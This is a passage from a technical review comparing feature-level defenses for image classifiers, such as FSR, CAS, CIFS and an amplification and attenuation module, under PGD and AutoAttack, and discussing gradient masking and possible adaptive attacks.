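| TRADES | 49.44 → 51.28% | 49.23 → 50.54% | 43.45 → 50.43% |
| MART | 49.15 → 53.69% | 48.38 → 51.42% | 44.68 → 53.76% |

With FSR, the transferred perturbations did more damage than PGD-100 under all three training schemes. Kim and colleagues compare the transferred perturbations with CW, which was stronger.

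This would normally be a sign of gradient masking, but the transfer results are strange even without FSR. Bai and colleagues' CAS network kept 85.80% accuracy against perturbations transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50, whereas a plain adversarially trained network kept only 46.56% in Kim and colleagues' transfer tests. A larger perturbation budget in those tests would explain the difference, but Kim and colleagues don't state their budget.

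The NAttack results have a similar problem, because this black-box attack reduced plain adversarial training to 39.55% accuracy, while AutoAttack reduced it only to 44.11%. NAttack was run on 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 13-point gain under NAttack is therefore much less trustworthy than the 2.3-point gain under AutoAttack.

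Kim and colleagues conclude from AutoAttack that the improvement comes from real robustness rather than obfuscated gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes a counterexample to this kind of inference, in which networks with a fully differentiable convolutional front end and a skip connection resisted PGD and AutoAttack's gradient attacks, including FAB, through gradient masking. FSR is also a differentiable convolutional block that adds its output to its input, though it comes near the end of the network. AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack could still be effective against single networks with such a front end, so the AutoAttack result is good evidence, though not proof, that FSR's gain is real.

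### No published attack on FSR

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack designed for FSR. The original paper and its supplement include no attack on the Separation Net, the Recalibration Net or the auxiliary classifier. Yan and colleagues had published their adaptive loss two years before the FSR paper, and Kim and colleagues credit the CAS and CIFS code as a basis for the FSR code.

Later researchers have mostly borrowed FSR's design. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) corrects the high-frequency part of the features with a three-layer convolutional network. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a similar correction, also trained to predict the true class, for systems that combine several views of an object. Zhou and colleagues avoid the question of whether their defense needs to be tested with a specially designed attack,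 because their extra layer is linear and merges into the final classifier after training. FSR's networks stay in place at test time, so an attacker can target them.

#### What an attack could optimise

FSR is differentiable throughout, so an attacker can begin with the end-to-end attack that Tramèr and colleagues recommend. Because a ResNet-18's final classifier is linear, the attacker can also see how much the correction contributes. Let $W_{k,c}$ be the final weight of channel $k$ for class $c$, let $\bar f_k$ be the channel's average before the module, and let $\bar c_k$ be the average of the correction. Apart from a constant, the margin of a wrong class $t$ over the true class $y$ is

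$$z_t - z_y = \sum_k (W_{k,t} - W_{k,y})\, \bar f_k + \sum_k (W_{k,t} - W_{k,y})\, \bar c_k$$

The attacker could multiply the second sum by a factor $\lambda$ and maximise the result. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the ordinary margin attack, and at $\lambda = 0$ the attacker ignores the correction. When $\lambda$ is large, the attacker mainly tries to make the Recalibration Net add evidence for the wrong class. The attacker should try several values, as in the tests of CAS.

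The mask may need separate treatment because its derivative with respect to the score, $m(1-m)/\tau$, can be very small. For a score of 1, it is about 0.0005, so the gradient contains almost no information about how to change the mask. Using a temperature of 1 only in the backward pass, which is a form of backward pass differentiable approximation, would raise the derivative to about 0.2.

With that gradient, the attacker could directly raise the scores of activations that support the wrong class. This would move those activations to the robust side, where the module leaves them uncorrected. The attacker's loss would combine the final margin with the average score of those activations.

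Attacks on intermediate layers have precedents. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that the inner layers of adversarially trained networks remain highly vulnerable, and introduced an attack on them about as strong as PGD. Zhou and colleagues cite a later attack on latent features that was very effective against many defenses.

Such an attack would probably weaken FSR less than the attack on the auxiliary classifier weakened CAS, because FSR has no discrete choice of class that hides the gradient. But FSR's gain is also small. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with adversarial training, lowering accuracy by another 2.3 points would cancel it.

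## Amplification and attenuation, and eight defenses compared under AutoAttack

Gonçalves and colleagues object that FSR's correction network is mostly extra standard layers, which makes it hard to say why it helps. Their own amplification and attenuation module uses a fixed formula and adds only 0.27 million parameters to a ResNet-18, compared with 1.26 million for FSR. They also retrained seven other defenses and compared them with their own under AutoAttack.

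### How the module scales channels

The idea comes from out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike a network's training data. Some detectors multiply an image's activations by a factor that depends on the share of their total that comes from the largest few, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Gonçalves and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a kind of unfamiliar input. But selecting the largest activations isn't differentiable, which contributed to the failure of k-winners-take-all, and the detectors' exponential formula can give very large factors. Gonçalves and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a learned mask and the exponential with logarithms.

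The module averages each of the layer's $C$ channels over its positions, then multiplies the resulting vector by a learned $C \times C$ matrix to get one score per channel. It uses the same Gumbel softmax function and temperature (0.1) as FSR to turn the scores into a mask $m$ whose entries are mostly close to 0 or 1.

Next, the module adds up the absolute values in each channel $c$ to get a magnitude $a_c$. It compares the total for the channels marked by the mask with the total for all channels:

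$$s_1 = \sum_c a_c \qquad s_2 = \sum_c a_c\, m_c \qquad f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

The factor $f$ always lies between 0 and 1. It determines a scale for each channel, and the module either subtracts or adds that share of the activation:

$$\mathrm{scale}_c = f\, m_c + (1-f)(1-m_c)$$

$$z^{\mathrm{att}}_c = z_c\,(1 - \mathrm{scale}_c) \qquad\qquad z^{\mathrm{amp}}_c = z_c\,(1 + \mathrm{scale}_c)$$

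The network uses the attenuated version, $z^{\mathrm{att}}$, to make its predictions. The amplified version serves only as a bad example during training.

Suppose the magnitudes add up to 1,000 and the marked channels account for half of that. Then $f$ is 0.90, and the multipliers are as follows.

| Channel | Multiplier when attenuating | Multiplier when amplifying |
|---|---|---|
| Marked ($m = 1$) | 0.10 | 1.90 |
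| Unmarked ($m = 0$) | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Because a logarithm grows slowly, $f$ stays fairly high even when the marked channels are weak. If they held only a tenth of the total, $f$ would still be 0.67. So the module usually cuts the marked channels sharply and the others slightly. In practice this is close to suppression, although Gonçalves and colleagues present it as an alternative.

### Training against the amplified copy

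Two extra losses use the amplified activations. Let $p'_{\mathrm{att}}$ be the prediction for an attacked image with attenuation, and $p_{\mathrm{amp}}$ the prediction for the clean image with amplification. The ranking loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = \max\big(L_{\mathrm{CE}}(p'_{\mathrm{att}}, y) - L_{\mathrm{CE}}(p_{\mathrm{amp}}, y),\; 0\big)$$

It is zero when the attenuated prediction has the lower cross-entropy loss. The network can achieve this by improving the attenuated prediction or by making the amplified one worse, which has no downside because the amplified prediction is never used at test time.

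The contrastive loss compares logits. It pulls the attenuated logits for the attacked image, $l'_{\mathrm{att}}$, towards those for the clean image, $l_{\mathrm{att}}$, and away from the amplified logits, $l_{\mathrm{amp}}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{cl}} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(l'_{\mathrm{att}},\, l_{\mathrm{att}})/T}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(l'_{\mathrm{att}},\, l_{\mathrm{att}})/T} + e^{\mathrm{sim}(l'_{\mathrm{att}},\, l_{\mathrm{amp}})/T}}$$

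Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity and $T$ is 10. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so at this temperature the loss stays between about 0.60 and 0.80, and its gradient with respect to the similarities is small and nearly constant. The total loss is the sum of the chosen adversarial training scheme's loss, the ranking loss, and five times the contrastive loss.

Amplification increased the network's confidence in its mistakes more than it reduced its accuracy. The amplified network classified 84.16% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.37% for the attenuated one, but its average confidence in its wrong predictions was 72%, compared with 35%. A confident mistake has a high cross-entropy loss, so overconfidence alone could satisfy much of the ranking loss.

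### Switching the module off

Gonçalves and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with the module on CIFAR-10, then changed what the module did. The first row of the table shows a separate network trained without the module.

| Output of the module | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module in training | 85.04% | 49.12% | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
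| Module switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| Attenuation (the normal setting) | 84.37% | 58.66% | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |
| Amplification | 84.16% | 50.38% | 47.81% | 50.69% | 45.92% |
| Unmarked channels only | 85.04% | 51.02% | 48.27% | 51.22% | 46.55% |
| Marked channels only | 32.40% | 19.65% | 19.26% | 16.34% | 15.13% |

Turning on attenuation raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 7.1 points, from 51.56% to 58.66%, but under AutoAttack by only 0.6 points, from 46.72% to 47.28%, or 56 of the 10,000 test images. With the module on, the network was 3.0 points more accurate under AutoAttack than the network trained without it, and 2.4 of those points remained with the module off. Most of the reliable gain therefore comes from the effect of the extra losses on the rest of the network during training.

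The last two rows show hard suppression. Keeping only the marked channels badly damaged the network, although its 32.40% clean accuracy is still well above guessing. Removing them gave 46.55% under AutoAttack, 0.7 points below attenuation and 0.2 below leaving everything in place. Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that suppression is inferior, which agrees with the case for FSR, but these AutoAttack differences are small. They also appear to have applied suppression to a network trained for attenuation, which would not be a fair test of suppression as a defense in its own right.

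#### Why PGD fails to find the examples

With the module on, accuracy was 9.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100. The gap was 2.2 points with the module off and 3.2 points when the model was trained without it. PGD evidently misses many adversarial examples when attenuation is on.

The CW results help explain why. Switching on attenuation raised accuracy under CW by 0.7 points, about the same as under AutoAttack. The benefit was large only under FGSM and PGD, which use the cross-entropy loss, whereas CW uses the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong one.

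One possible reason is that an attacker can raise the cross-entropy loss by shrinking all the logits, without causing a mistake. Suppose three classes have logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0, and the first is correct.

| What the attacker does | Logits | Cross-entropy loss | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0, 1.9, 0 | 0.71 | −0.10 | Correct |
| Halves every logit | 1.0, 0.95, 0 | 0.84 | −0.05 | Correct |
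| Swaps the top two | 1.94, 1.96, 0 | 0.77 | 0.02 | Wrong |

An attacker maximising the cross-entropy loss would choose the second row over the third and fail, whereas one using the margin loss would choose the third. Logits can be shrunk in any network, but the module may make this easier, because an attacker who gets a channel marked can cut its activation by nine tenths.

The paper's histogram of activations fits this account. In the network with the module, attacked images produced an extra group of very small activations that clean images did not, and the module shrank them further. Gonçalves and colleagues suspect that these are patterns that the perturbation induces and the module then suppresses. They could also be what remains after PGD has used its perturbation budget to shrink activations, but nobody has tested either explanation.

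The other ablations follow the same pattern. All the rows in the next table use an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Version | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Full module | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 58.02% | 46.70% |
| Without the ranking loss | 51.41% | 45.41% |
| Extra cross-entropy loss instead of the ranking loss | 53.50% | 46.73% |
| Linear factor, $f = s_2/s_1$ | 51.95% | 46.85% |
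| On-off mask | 52.23% | 46.83% |
| Module after the first block instead of the last | 52.12% | 47.02% |

The last four changes each lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points under PGD-20 but by at most 0.6 under AutoAttack. The logarithmic formula, which Gonçalves and colleagues describe as significantly better than the alternatives, has that advantage only under the weaker attacks. Across the eight formulas they tried, AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 46.13% to 47.28%.

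With an on-off mask, the linear version leaves the marked channels with a total magnitude of $s_2(1 - s_2/s_1)$ and the unmarked ones with $(s_1 - s_2)\,s_2/s_1$. These totals are equal, so the linear version can't favour either group, yet it lost only 0.4 points under AutoAttack.

The on-off mask also provides evidence that PGD's failure is probably not due to a hidden gradient. Its hard threshold passes no gradient back to the channel scores, so PGD has no gradient to use for changing the mask. But PGD-100 worked normally on that version, leaving 50.10% accuracy, 3.3 points more than AutoAttack left. PGD had trouble only with the smooth mask, whose gradient an attacker can follow. This again suggests that following the gradient raises the loss without causing a mistake. On a wide 34-layer network, the on-off mask kept only about half of the module's gain under AutoAttack, so the smooth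 mask may help more there.

Using modules after both the third and fourth blocks of the ResNet-18 lowered clean accuracy to 71.13% and AutoAttack accuracy to 36.87%.

#### The checks for gradient masking

The supplement applies three of the tests that Athalye and colleagues recommend. Accuracy fell as the number of PGD steps rose from 1 to 200 and as the perturbation budget grew from 2/255 to 64/255. Within AutoAttack, the black-box Square Attack was weaker than each of the three white-box attacks.

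The third result is good evidence that the gradients are at least partly useful. The first two are weaker evidence because both use PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Gonçalves and colleagues take the steady gap between the curves with and without the module as a sign of stable robustness, but an attack that kept optimizing the wrong objective would also produce a steady gap.

None of the tests specifically targets the mask or the scaling factor. A simple test would compute perturbations with the module switched off and apply them with it on, which is an instance of backward pass differentiable approximation. Under PGD-100, the network's accuracy was 48.87% without attenuation and 57.01% with it, so if most of the perturbations transferred, they would lower accuracy more than attacking the module directly. An attacker could also hold the multipliers fixed while computing the gradient, or maximise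 the DLR loss, which does not depend on the overall scale of the logits.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the Gumbel softmax still draws random numbers at test time. If it does, the attacker should average over them.

### The eight defenses compared

The comparison covers 18 combinations of two networks (ResNet-18 and a wide 34-layer network), three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) and three training schemes (standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART). Gonçalves and colleagues trained each competing defense with its official code and recommended settings.

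Four of the defenses are new here:

- FPCM, from 2023, adjusts the balance of low and high frequencies in the feature maps, because perturbations often show up in the high ones.
- RiFT, also from 2023, fine-tunes a network after adversarial training.
- EMFF, from 2025, estimates how uncertain the features in several layers are and uses this to refine them.
- FTA2C, from 2026, extends FSR's correction step by aligning the features of clean and attacked images, and nearly doubles the size of a ResNet-18.

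The table summarises the change in AutoAttack accuracy that each defense made relative to the same training scheme without it.

| Defense | Settings above the baseline | Worst change | Best change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0 of 18 | −2.13 | −0.68 | −1.25 |
| CIFS | 0 of 18 | −1.82 | −0.51 | −1.11 |
| FTA2C | 11 of 18 | −1.63 | +1.70 | +0.13 |
| FSR | 14 of 18 | −1.80 | +1.64 | +0.21 |
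| FPCM | 12 of 18 | −2.42 | +2.99 | +0.50 |
| RiFT | 16 of 18 | −0.86 | +1.93 | +0.64 |
| EMFF | 17 of 18 | −0.27 | +2.76 | +1.32 |
| Amplification and attenuation | 18 of 18 | +0.87 | +4.26 | +2.28 |

Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS fell below the baseline every time, even in settings where they beat it under PGD-100. For example, on the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, CIFS gained 1.9 points under PGD-100 but lost 0.6 under AutoAttack.

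FSR usually helped a little. It hurt only on CIFAR-100 with the wide network and on Tiny ImageNet with the ResNet-18, so its effect depended more on the pairing of network and dataset than on the type of training. FTA2C adds more than eight times as many parameters to the ResNet-18 as FSR does, but its average gain was no larger.

Of the eight defenses, only the amplification and attenuation module improved on the baseline in every setting. Gonçalves and colleagues write that it had the highest AutoAttack accuracy under all three training schemes. But on Tiny ImageNet with the wide network, EMFF beat it under both TRADES and MART, and FPCM beat it under TRADES.

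Two rows for RiFT look like copying errors. On the wide network, its MART results for CIFAR-10 repeat its TRADES results to the last digit, and its MART results for CIFAR-100 repeat those for standard adversarial training. Leaving out these two rows doesn't change RiFT's average gain.

The comparison favours the new module to some extent. Its designers chose its position, loss weights and temperatures by testing variants on CIFAR-10, which they also used to report results, while the rival modules kept settings that others had chosen for different training recipes. This advantage could explain differences of about a point between modules, but probably not the consistent order at the top and bottom of the table.

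#### How strong were the baselines?

A weak baseline can make a module look more effective. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, which proposes a module that corrects high-frequency features, reports AutoAttack results for plain training schemes on the same wide network. The next table compares these results with the 2026 figures.

| Dataset and training scheme | No module, 2026 | Amplification and attenuation, 2026 | No module, *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* |
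|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 48.18% | 51.62% | 51.69% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.33% | 51.41% | 53.40% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 48.51% | 50.59% | 51.10% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 23.70% | 27.68% | 27.86% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 25.51% | 26.46% | 25.94% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 23.96% | 28.22% | 28.57% |

In five of the six cases, the other group's network without a module was at least as robust as the 2026 network with one. Early stopping probably explains this result for standard adversarial training, because the other group followed Rice and colleagues and chose its checkpoint using held-out images. The 2026 paper doesn't say which checkpoint it tested.

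The module's gains of 2 to 4 points on the wide network are no larger than the differences between the two groups' results with standard adversarial training. On the ResNet-18, Bai and colleagues reached 46.58% with standard adversarial training at the best checkpoint, only 0.7 points below the amplification and attenuation module. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the module might still improve a stronger baseline.

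FSR and FPCM did better in that other comparison, where they raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.69% to 53.03% and 52.86%, gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points. In the 2026 comparison, FSR raised the same network's accuracy by 0.6 points and FPCM lowered it by 0.8. A module's effect can thus change sign between groups even when the architecture, dataset and nominal attack are the same.

### Why the results for CAS and CIFS conflict

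Five groups have published AutoAttack results for CAS and three for CIFS. All the figures in the table are for CIFAR-10. They use standard adversarial training, except the *FACM* result, which uses TRADES.

| Source | Network | Checkpoint | No module | With CAS | With CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-18 | Best | 46.58% | 47.40% | – |
| Bai and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-18 | Last | 41.90% | 44.74% | – |
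| Yan and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-18 | Last | 44.00% | 42.70% | 46.20% |
| Yan and colleagues, 2021 | Wide, 28 layers | Last | 47.20% | 46.55% | 49.75% |
| *FACM*, 2022 | Wide, 16 layers | Not stated | 47.2% | 42.7% | – |
| Kim and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-18 | Not stated | 44.11% | 44.23% | 43.94% |
| Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-18 | Not stated | 44.28% | 43.40% | 43.65% |
| Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026 | Wide, 34 layers | Not stated | 48.18% | 46.62% | 46.59% |

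The CAS and CIFS papers each reported a gain under AutoAttack for their own module, but later groups mostly found none. Differences in training and testing could produce much of this pattern unintentionally, though it is natural to suspect choices that favoured each paper's own method.

#### Checkpoint and training recipe

The disagreement about CIFS is the larger one. On the ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, Yan and colleagues found a gain of 2.2 points and Gonçalves and colleagues a loss of 0.6, a difference of 2.8. Both groups also ran PGD-100, under which the gain was 4.0 points in 2021 and 1.9 in 2026. So about 2.0 of the 2.8 points were already present under a similar attack and must come mainly from the networks themselves. The remaining 0.8 arose in the step from PGD-100 to AutoAttack.

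The 2021 and 2026 networks differ mostly in the baseline without a module, whose accuracy under PGD-100 rose by 2.8 points, compared with 0.8 for the network with CIFS. The 2021 baseline had overfitted badly by its last checkpoint. Yan and colleagues trained for 120 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 75, which left 45 epochs for robust overfitting to develop. The 2026 networks had the same cut but stopped at epoch 100 and used a stronger weight decay. Even if the 2026 figures are from the last checkpoint, that baseline had less time to overfit.

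This fits the earlier finding that CIFS mainly slows overfitting. Checkpoint choice and training length probably matter more for CIFS than the other causes. They also explain most of the 2.8-point gain that Bai and colleagues found for CAS at the last checkpoint.

#### Attacks and test images

The 2021 evaluation of CIFS left out parts of AutoAttack, and this omission may have raised the measured accuracy more with CIFS than without it. In all six CIFAR-10 settings in the 2026 results, CIFS's accuracy relative to its baseline was 1.4 to 2.6 points lower under the full AutoAttack than under PGD-100. Some part of AutoAttack therefore works particularly well against CIFS.

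The targeted attacks are a plausible candidate because one of them might push the true class out of the top two, which the CIFS mask depends on. This is a guess, since Gonçalves and colleagues break down the results by attack for their own module but not for CIFS.

The 2021 tests also used only 2,000 images. The resulting random error is too small to explain the whole disagreement over CIFS, but large enough to make the 1.3-point loss for CAS uncertain.

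#### The output under attack

When Yan and colleagues tested CAS, its accuracy under PGD-20 was 88.45% when the attack targeted only the final output and 49.76% when it used the joint loss from training. The 2026 PGD-20 figure from Gonçalves and colleagues, 50.02%, is close to the joint-loss result. They used the official CAS code, which suggests that their PGD attack included the auxiliary classifier, although their paper doesn't mention it.

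AutoAttack normally targets only the final output, yet in 2026 it lowered CAS's accuracy to 43.40%, close to the 43.22% Yan and colleagues got with PGD-100 on the first auxiliary classifier. The match may be partly coincidence, since the networks differ, but it suggests that AutoAttack finds most of the examples that the specialized attack finds. The choice of which output to attack therefore affects the PGD results much more than the AutoAttack results.

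#### Variation between training runs

None of these papers reports AutoAttack results for repeated training runs, so we don't know how much the results for CAS and CIFS normally vary from run to run. Kim and colleagues' figures for both defenses are within 0.2 points of the baseline, which is compatible with a small gain, a small loss or no effect.

The 2026 results are unlikely to be due to chance, though. If CAS had no effect and the 18 comparisons were independent, all 18 would come out negative about once in 260,000 tries. The module may do slight harm, or its recommended settings may not suit the newer training recipe.

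*FACM* reported that adding CAS to TRADES lowered accuracy by 4.5 points under AutoAttack and 4.9 under PGD, a much larger loss than anyone else found. Clean accuracy hardly changed. *FACM* proposed a rival defense and used a smaller network, so a poor match between the module and the network could explain the loss.

CAS probably doesn't improve accuracy under AutoAttack and may lower it by about a point. CIFS probably helps only if the network has trained for too long. Training each network several times and testing both checkpoints with the full AutoAttack would settle the matter, and would take little compute for a ResNet-18.

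### The limits of AutoAttack

AutoAttack has become the standard for such comparisons partly through RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses it to rank hundreds of models. The leading models there differ greatly from the networks in the 2026 comparison. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues estimated in 2025 that running AutoAttack on the top two CIFAR-10 models would take about 115 and 177 hours on one GPU. They also note that additional training images, real or synthetic, can improve robustness significantly. The module comparisons use neither very large networks nor extra data, so they test whether a module improves a modest network, but not whether it would improve the best available defense.

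AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. Pan and colleagues designed an attack that lets the perturbation exceed the budget during the first 10 of every 30 steps, by a margin that shrinks as the attack goes on. The attack then returns to the allowed region and refines the perturbation. Only perturbations within the original budget count as successes. Temporarily exceeding the budget helps the attack escape from points where every small permitted step lowers the loss.

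This attack found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 54 of 60 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, using about 1/46 as many forward passes. It also found more on 28 of 30 CIFAR-100 models and 13 of 15 ImageNet models. AutoAttack accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, even for models that nobody suspects of gradient masking.

The attack of Pan and colleagues is as standardised as AutoAttack, and neither is designed around a particular module. The attack on the auxiliary classifier of CAS was designed around that module, and it produced results similar to AutoAttack's. AutoAttack is the most demanding published test of FSR and of the amplification and attenuation module, and the gains to be checked are only a few points.

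## What the results say about channel scores

CAS, CIFS and the separation step of FSR rest on much the same inference:

- An attack raises certain channels above their level on clean images.
- Those channels are non-robust.
- A score calculated for each image finds them.
- Shrinking the channels with bad scores removes what the attacker uses.

If all of these premises were true, the masked network would be harder to attack. CAS doesn't make a network more robust under the strongest attacks, so at least one premise must be false for CAS, but we can't tell which from robust accuracy alone.

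### Do attacks raise particular channels?

This premise has the best support. Bai and colleagues ranked channels by how often they activate, and Yan and colleagues ranked them by weight. Both found that attacked images activated many low-ranked channels more than clean images did.

A histogram by Gonçalves and colleagues shows that clean and attacked images had similar distributions of average activations in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without their module. This result is compatible with the previous finding, despite seeming to contradict it, because a histogram doesn't show which channel has which value. If an attack lowers one channel from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises another from 0.1 to 0.9, the histogram stays the same. Together, the findings suggest that attacks on such a network mostly redistribute activation among the channels.

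The premise doesn't establish much, however, since any successful attack was bound to change some channels.

### Are the raised channels non-robust?

Bai and colleagues called the rarely active channels non-robust by intuition, without measuring any channel's robustness. They expect robust channels to detect patterns that most images of a class share, and so to activate often, while non-robust channels activate rarely. By this reasoning, a channel that responds to a fine texture found in almost every picture of a ship would count as robust, even if an attacker could easily erase the texture.

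Measuring a channel's robustness directly, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, means attacking that channel. For a given class, the attacker would push the channel down on images of that class and up on all others. Two attacks on each image, one in each direction, therefore cover every class. With 512 channels, that makes 1,024 attacks per image. Yan and colleagues needed 53 seconds to run PGD-20 on a ResNet-18 for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At that speed, measuring every channel on 1,000 images would take about an hour and a half. This is far too slow for a defense that scores each new image. It is easily fast enough for a one-off check that the score finds the right channels, but neither the CAS paper nor the CIFS paper includes such a check.

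*Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) measures the robustness of every convolutional kernel in a network's second layer, using a measure based on mutual information instead of correlation with the label. Kernels in adversarially trained networks were clearly more robust than those in ordinary networks, and the difference was larger in higher layers. These results show that one can measure the robustness of individual kernels and that training affects it, but not that attacks activate the least robust kernels most.

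*Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) uses a simpler measure, the average change in a layer's feature values under PGD. Adversarial training reduced this change and made the networks slightly more resistant to the attack. Like the vulnerability formula in adversarial neural pruning, the measure doesn't account for whether the change affects a feature's link to the label. It is also an average over the whole layer, so it doesn't provide scores for individual channels.

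### What the scores measure

None of the scores is a measurement of robustness in this sense.

| Score | How the module obtains it | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| CAS | The auxiliary classifier's weight for its predicted class | The channel is evidence for that class |
| CIFS | The gradient of the auxiliary classifier's top two logits | Raising the channel raises those logits |
| FSR | A small network trained to separate evidence for the true class from evidence for the likeliest mistake | The activation seems to support the true class |
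| Worst-case link to the label | An attack on the channel itself | The channel still indicates the class after the attack |

None of the three modules measures how far an attacker could move a channel. FSR comes closest, because it trains on attacked images with a loss designed to find evidence of a mistake. But an activation that supports the true class on one attacked image could still be easy to reverse with a different perturbation.

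#### Relevance and robustness in opposite orders

An invented network with two channels and two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, shows how much relevance and robustness can differ. Each channel has mean zero and variance one. Its value is the label times a constant, plus bell-shaped noise that is independent of the other channel's. The attacker can simultaneously shift channel A by 1.2 and channel B by 0.2.

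| Channel | Average of $y \cdot f$, clean | Average of $y \cdot f$, attacked | Weight after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The weights are those that best predict the label on clean data in the least-squares sense. With $E[f_A f_B] = 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, they solve

$$w_A + 0.54\, w_B = 0.9 \qquad\qquad 0.54\, w_A + w_B = 0.6$$

Channel A gets five times the weight of channel B because it is the better predictor on clean data. A defense that selects channels by relevance would therefore keep A, even though one that selects for robustness would remove it because its link to the label reverses under attack.

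| Channels used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with the trained weights | 99% | 32% |
| Both, after multiplying each channel by its weight, as in CAS | 98% | 26% |
| A only | 98% | 25% |
| B only | 77% | 69% |

Multiplying the channels by their weights makes the network slightly easier to attack. Removing the more relevant channel more than doubles the network's accuracy under attack but greatly reduces its clean accuracy.

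#### Why adversarial training narrows the gap

The example assumes ordinary training, but CAS and CIFS train their auxiliary classifiers on attacked images. With a perfect training attack and one of the usual losses, the best weight for channel A would be zero, because including A could only hurt under attack. Ranking the channels by weight would then give the same order as ranking them by robustness.

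This is the best argument for using relevance as a score, but it also makes the mask less useful. If the weights already reflect how useful each channel is under attack, the final classifier gives the bad channels little or no weight even without a mask. A mask could still help in real networks, which are trained on imperfect attacks, or in earlier layers, where a channel's usefulness depends on the image. But the auxiliary classifier is trained on the same imperfect attacks as the rest of the network, so it may well make the same mistakes.

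### Does suppression reach the intended channels?

As Yan and colleagues point out, the CAS paper never showed that CAS suppresses the intended channels. Bai and colleagues write that CAS suppresses "all channels, especially those low frequency ones", so by their own description it is only partly selective. Plotting the mask weights against how often each channel activates on clean images would have answered the objection.

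The CAS paper also proposes a more general rule, that a network is more robust when clean and attacked images activate its channels with similar frequencies. Prototype conformity loss, one of the defenses compared, fits this rule. It trains a network to cluster the features of each class, but the network still activated many redundant channels under attack and kept only 24.68% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 48.88% for CAS.

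k-winners-take-all doesn't fit, since it hardly suppressed the rarely used channels but did slightly better than CAS under the same attack. PGD-20 greatly overstates its robustness, but then PGD-20 results can't confirm the rule either. Four defenses that differ in many other ways are too few to test it.

CIFS answers the objection better because its plots show that the low-weight channels became less active, though this does not establish whether the attacker depended on them.

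### Activation differences and causes of error

A large rise in a channel's average activation may have little to do with the error. In a ResNet-18 one can calculate each channel's share exactly, because the final classifier is linear. Let $\bar f_k$ be the average of channel $k$ on the clean image and $\bar f'_k$ its average on the attacked one. With final weights $W$, true class $y$ and wrong class $t$, the channel lowers the true class's margin by

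$$(W_{k,y} - W_{k,t})\,(\bar f_k - \bar f'_k)$$

Suppose one channel's activation rises by 0.8, and its weights are 0.28 for the true class and 0.30 for the wrong one. The rise lowers the margin by 0.016. If another channel, with weights of 0.9 and −0.4, falls by only 0.2, the margin drops by 0.26, about 16 times as much. The first channel would look like the problem in a plot of activations, but a mask that shrinks it would barely help, and no mask based on over-activation would restore the second.

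Yan and colleagues partly allow for this by using the weights. They correctly note that raising a channel with a negative weight for the true class lowers that class's score. But they plot activations averaged over all the images of a class, and different images are usually pushed towards different wrong classes. A channel's contribution to an error depends on its weights for both the true class and the wrong one, and averaging over many wrong classes hides this.

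A channel that accounts for most of the change on one attacked image may not be necessary to the attack. The attacker used it because it was the easiest option within the budget. If a defense blocks that channel, a new attack may cause the same error through others with little extra effort. To test this, a researcher would have to attack the network again after restoring or removing the channel. Reusing the old perturbation would show only whether that perturbation depended on the channel.

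### The attacker also controls the score

The module calculates its score from the attacked image, so the attacker can change the score too, as the attack on CAS's auxiliary classifier showed.

The problem is hard to avoid for scores that depend on the class. CAS has one mask per class, so the mask identifies the predicted class. A CAS mask that an attacker couldn't change would therefore amount to a robust classifier, and the network could use its prediction directly. If the auxiliary classifier is no more robust than an ordinary adversarially trained network, the mask can't be either.

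CIFS reduces this dependence because its mask identifies only a pair of classes. FSR and the amplification and attenuation module calculate their masks without choosing a class, so their masks might be harder to corrupt, but they still depend on the attacked image.

A fixed mask, as in adversarial neural pruning, removes this opportunity altogether, but it has to treat every image alike.

### The network adapts to its mask

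Designers usually justify a channel score by plotting the activations of a network without a mask. They then train a new network with the mask, and its channels may have quite different roles.

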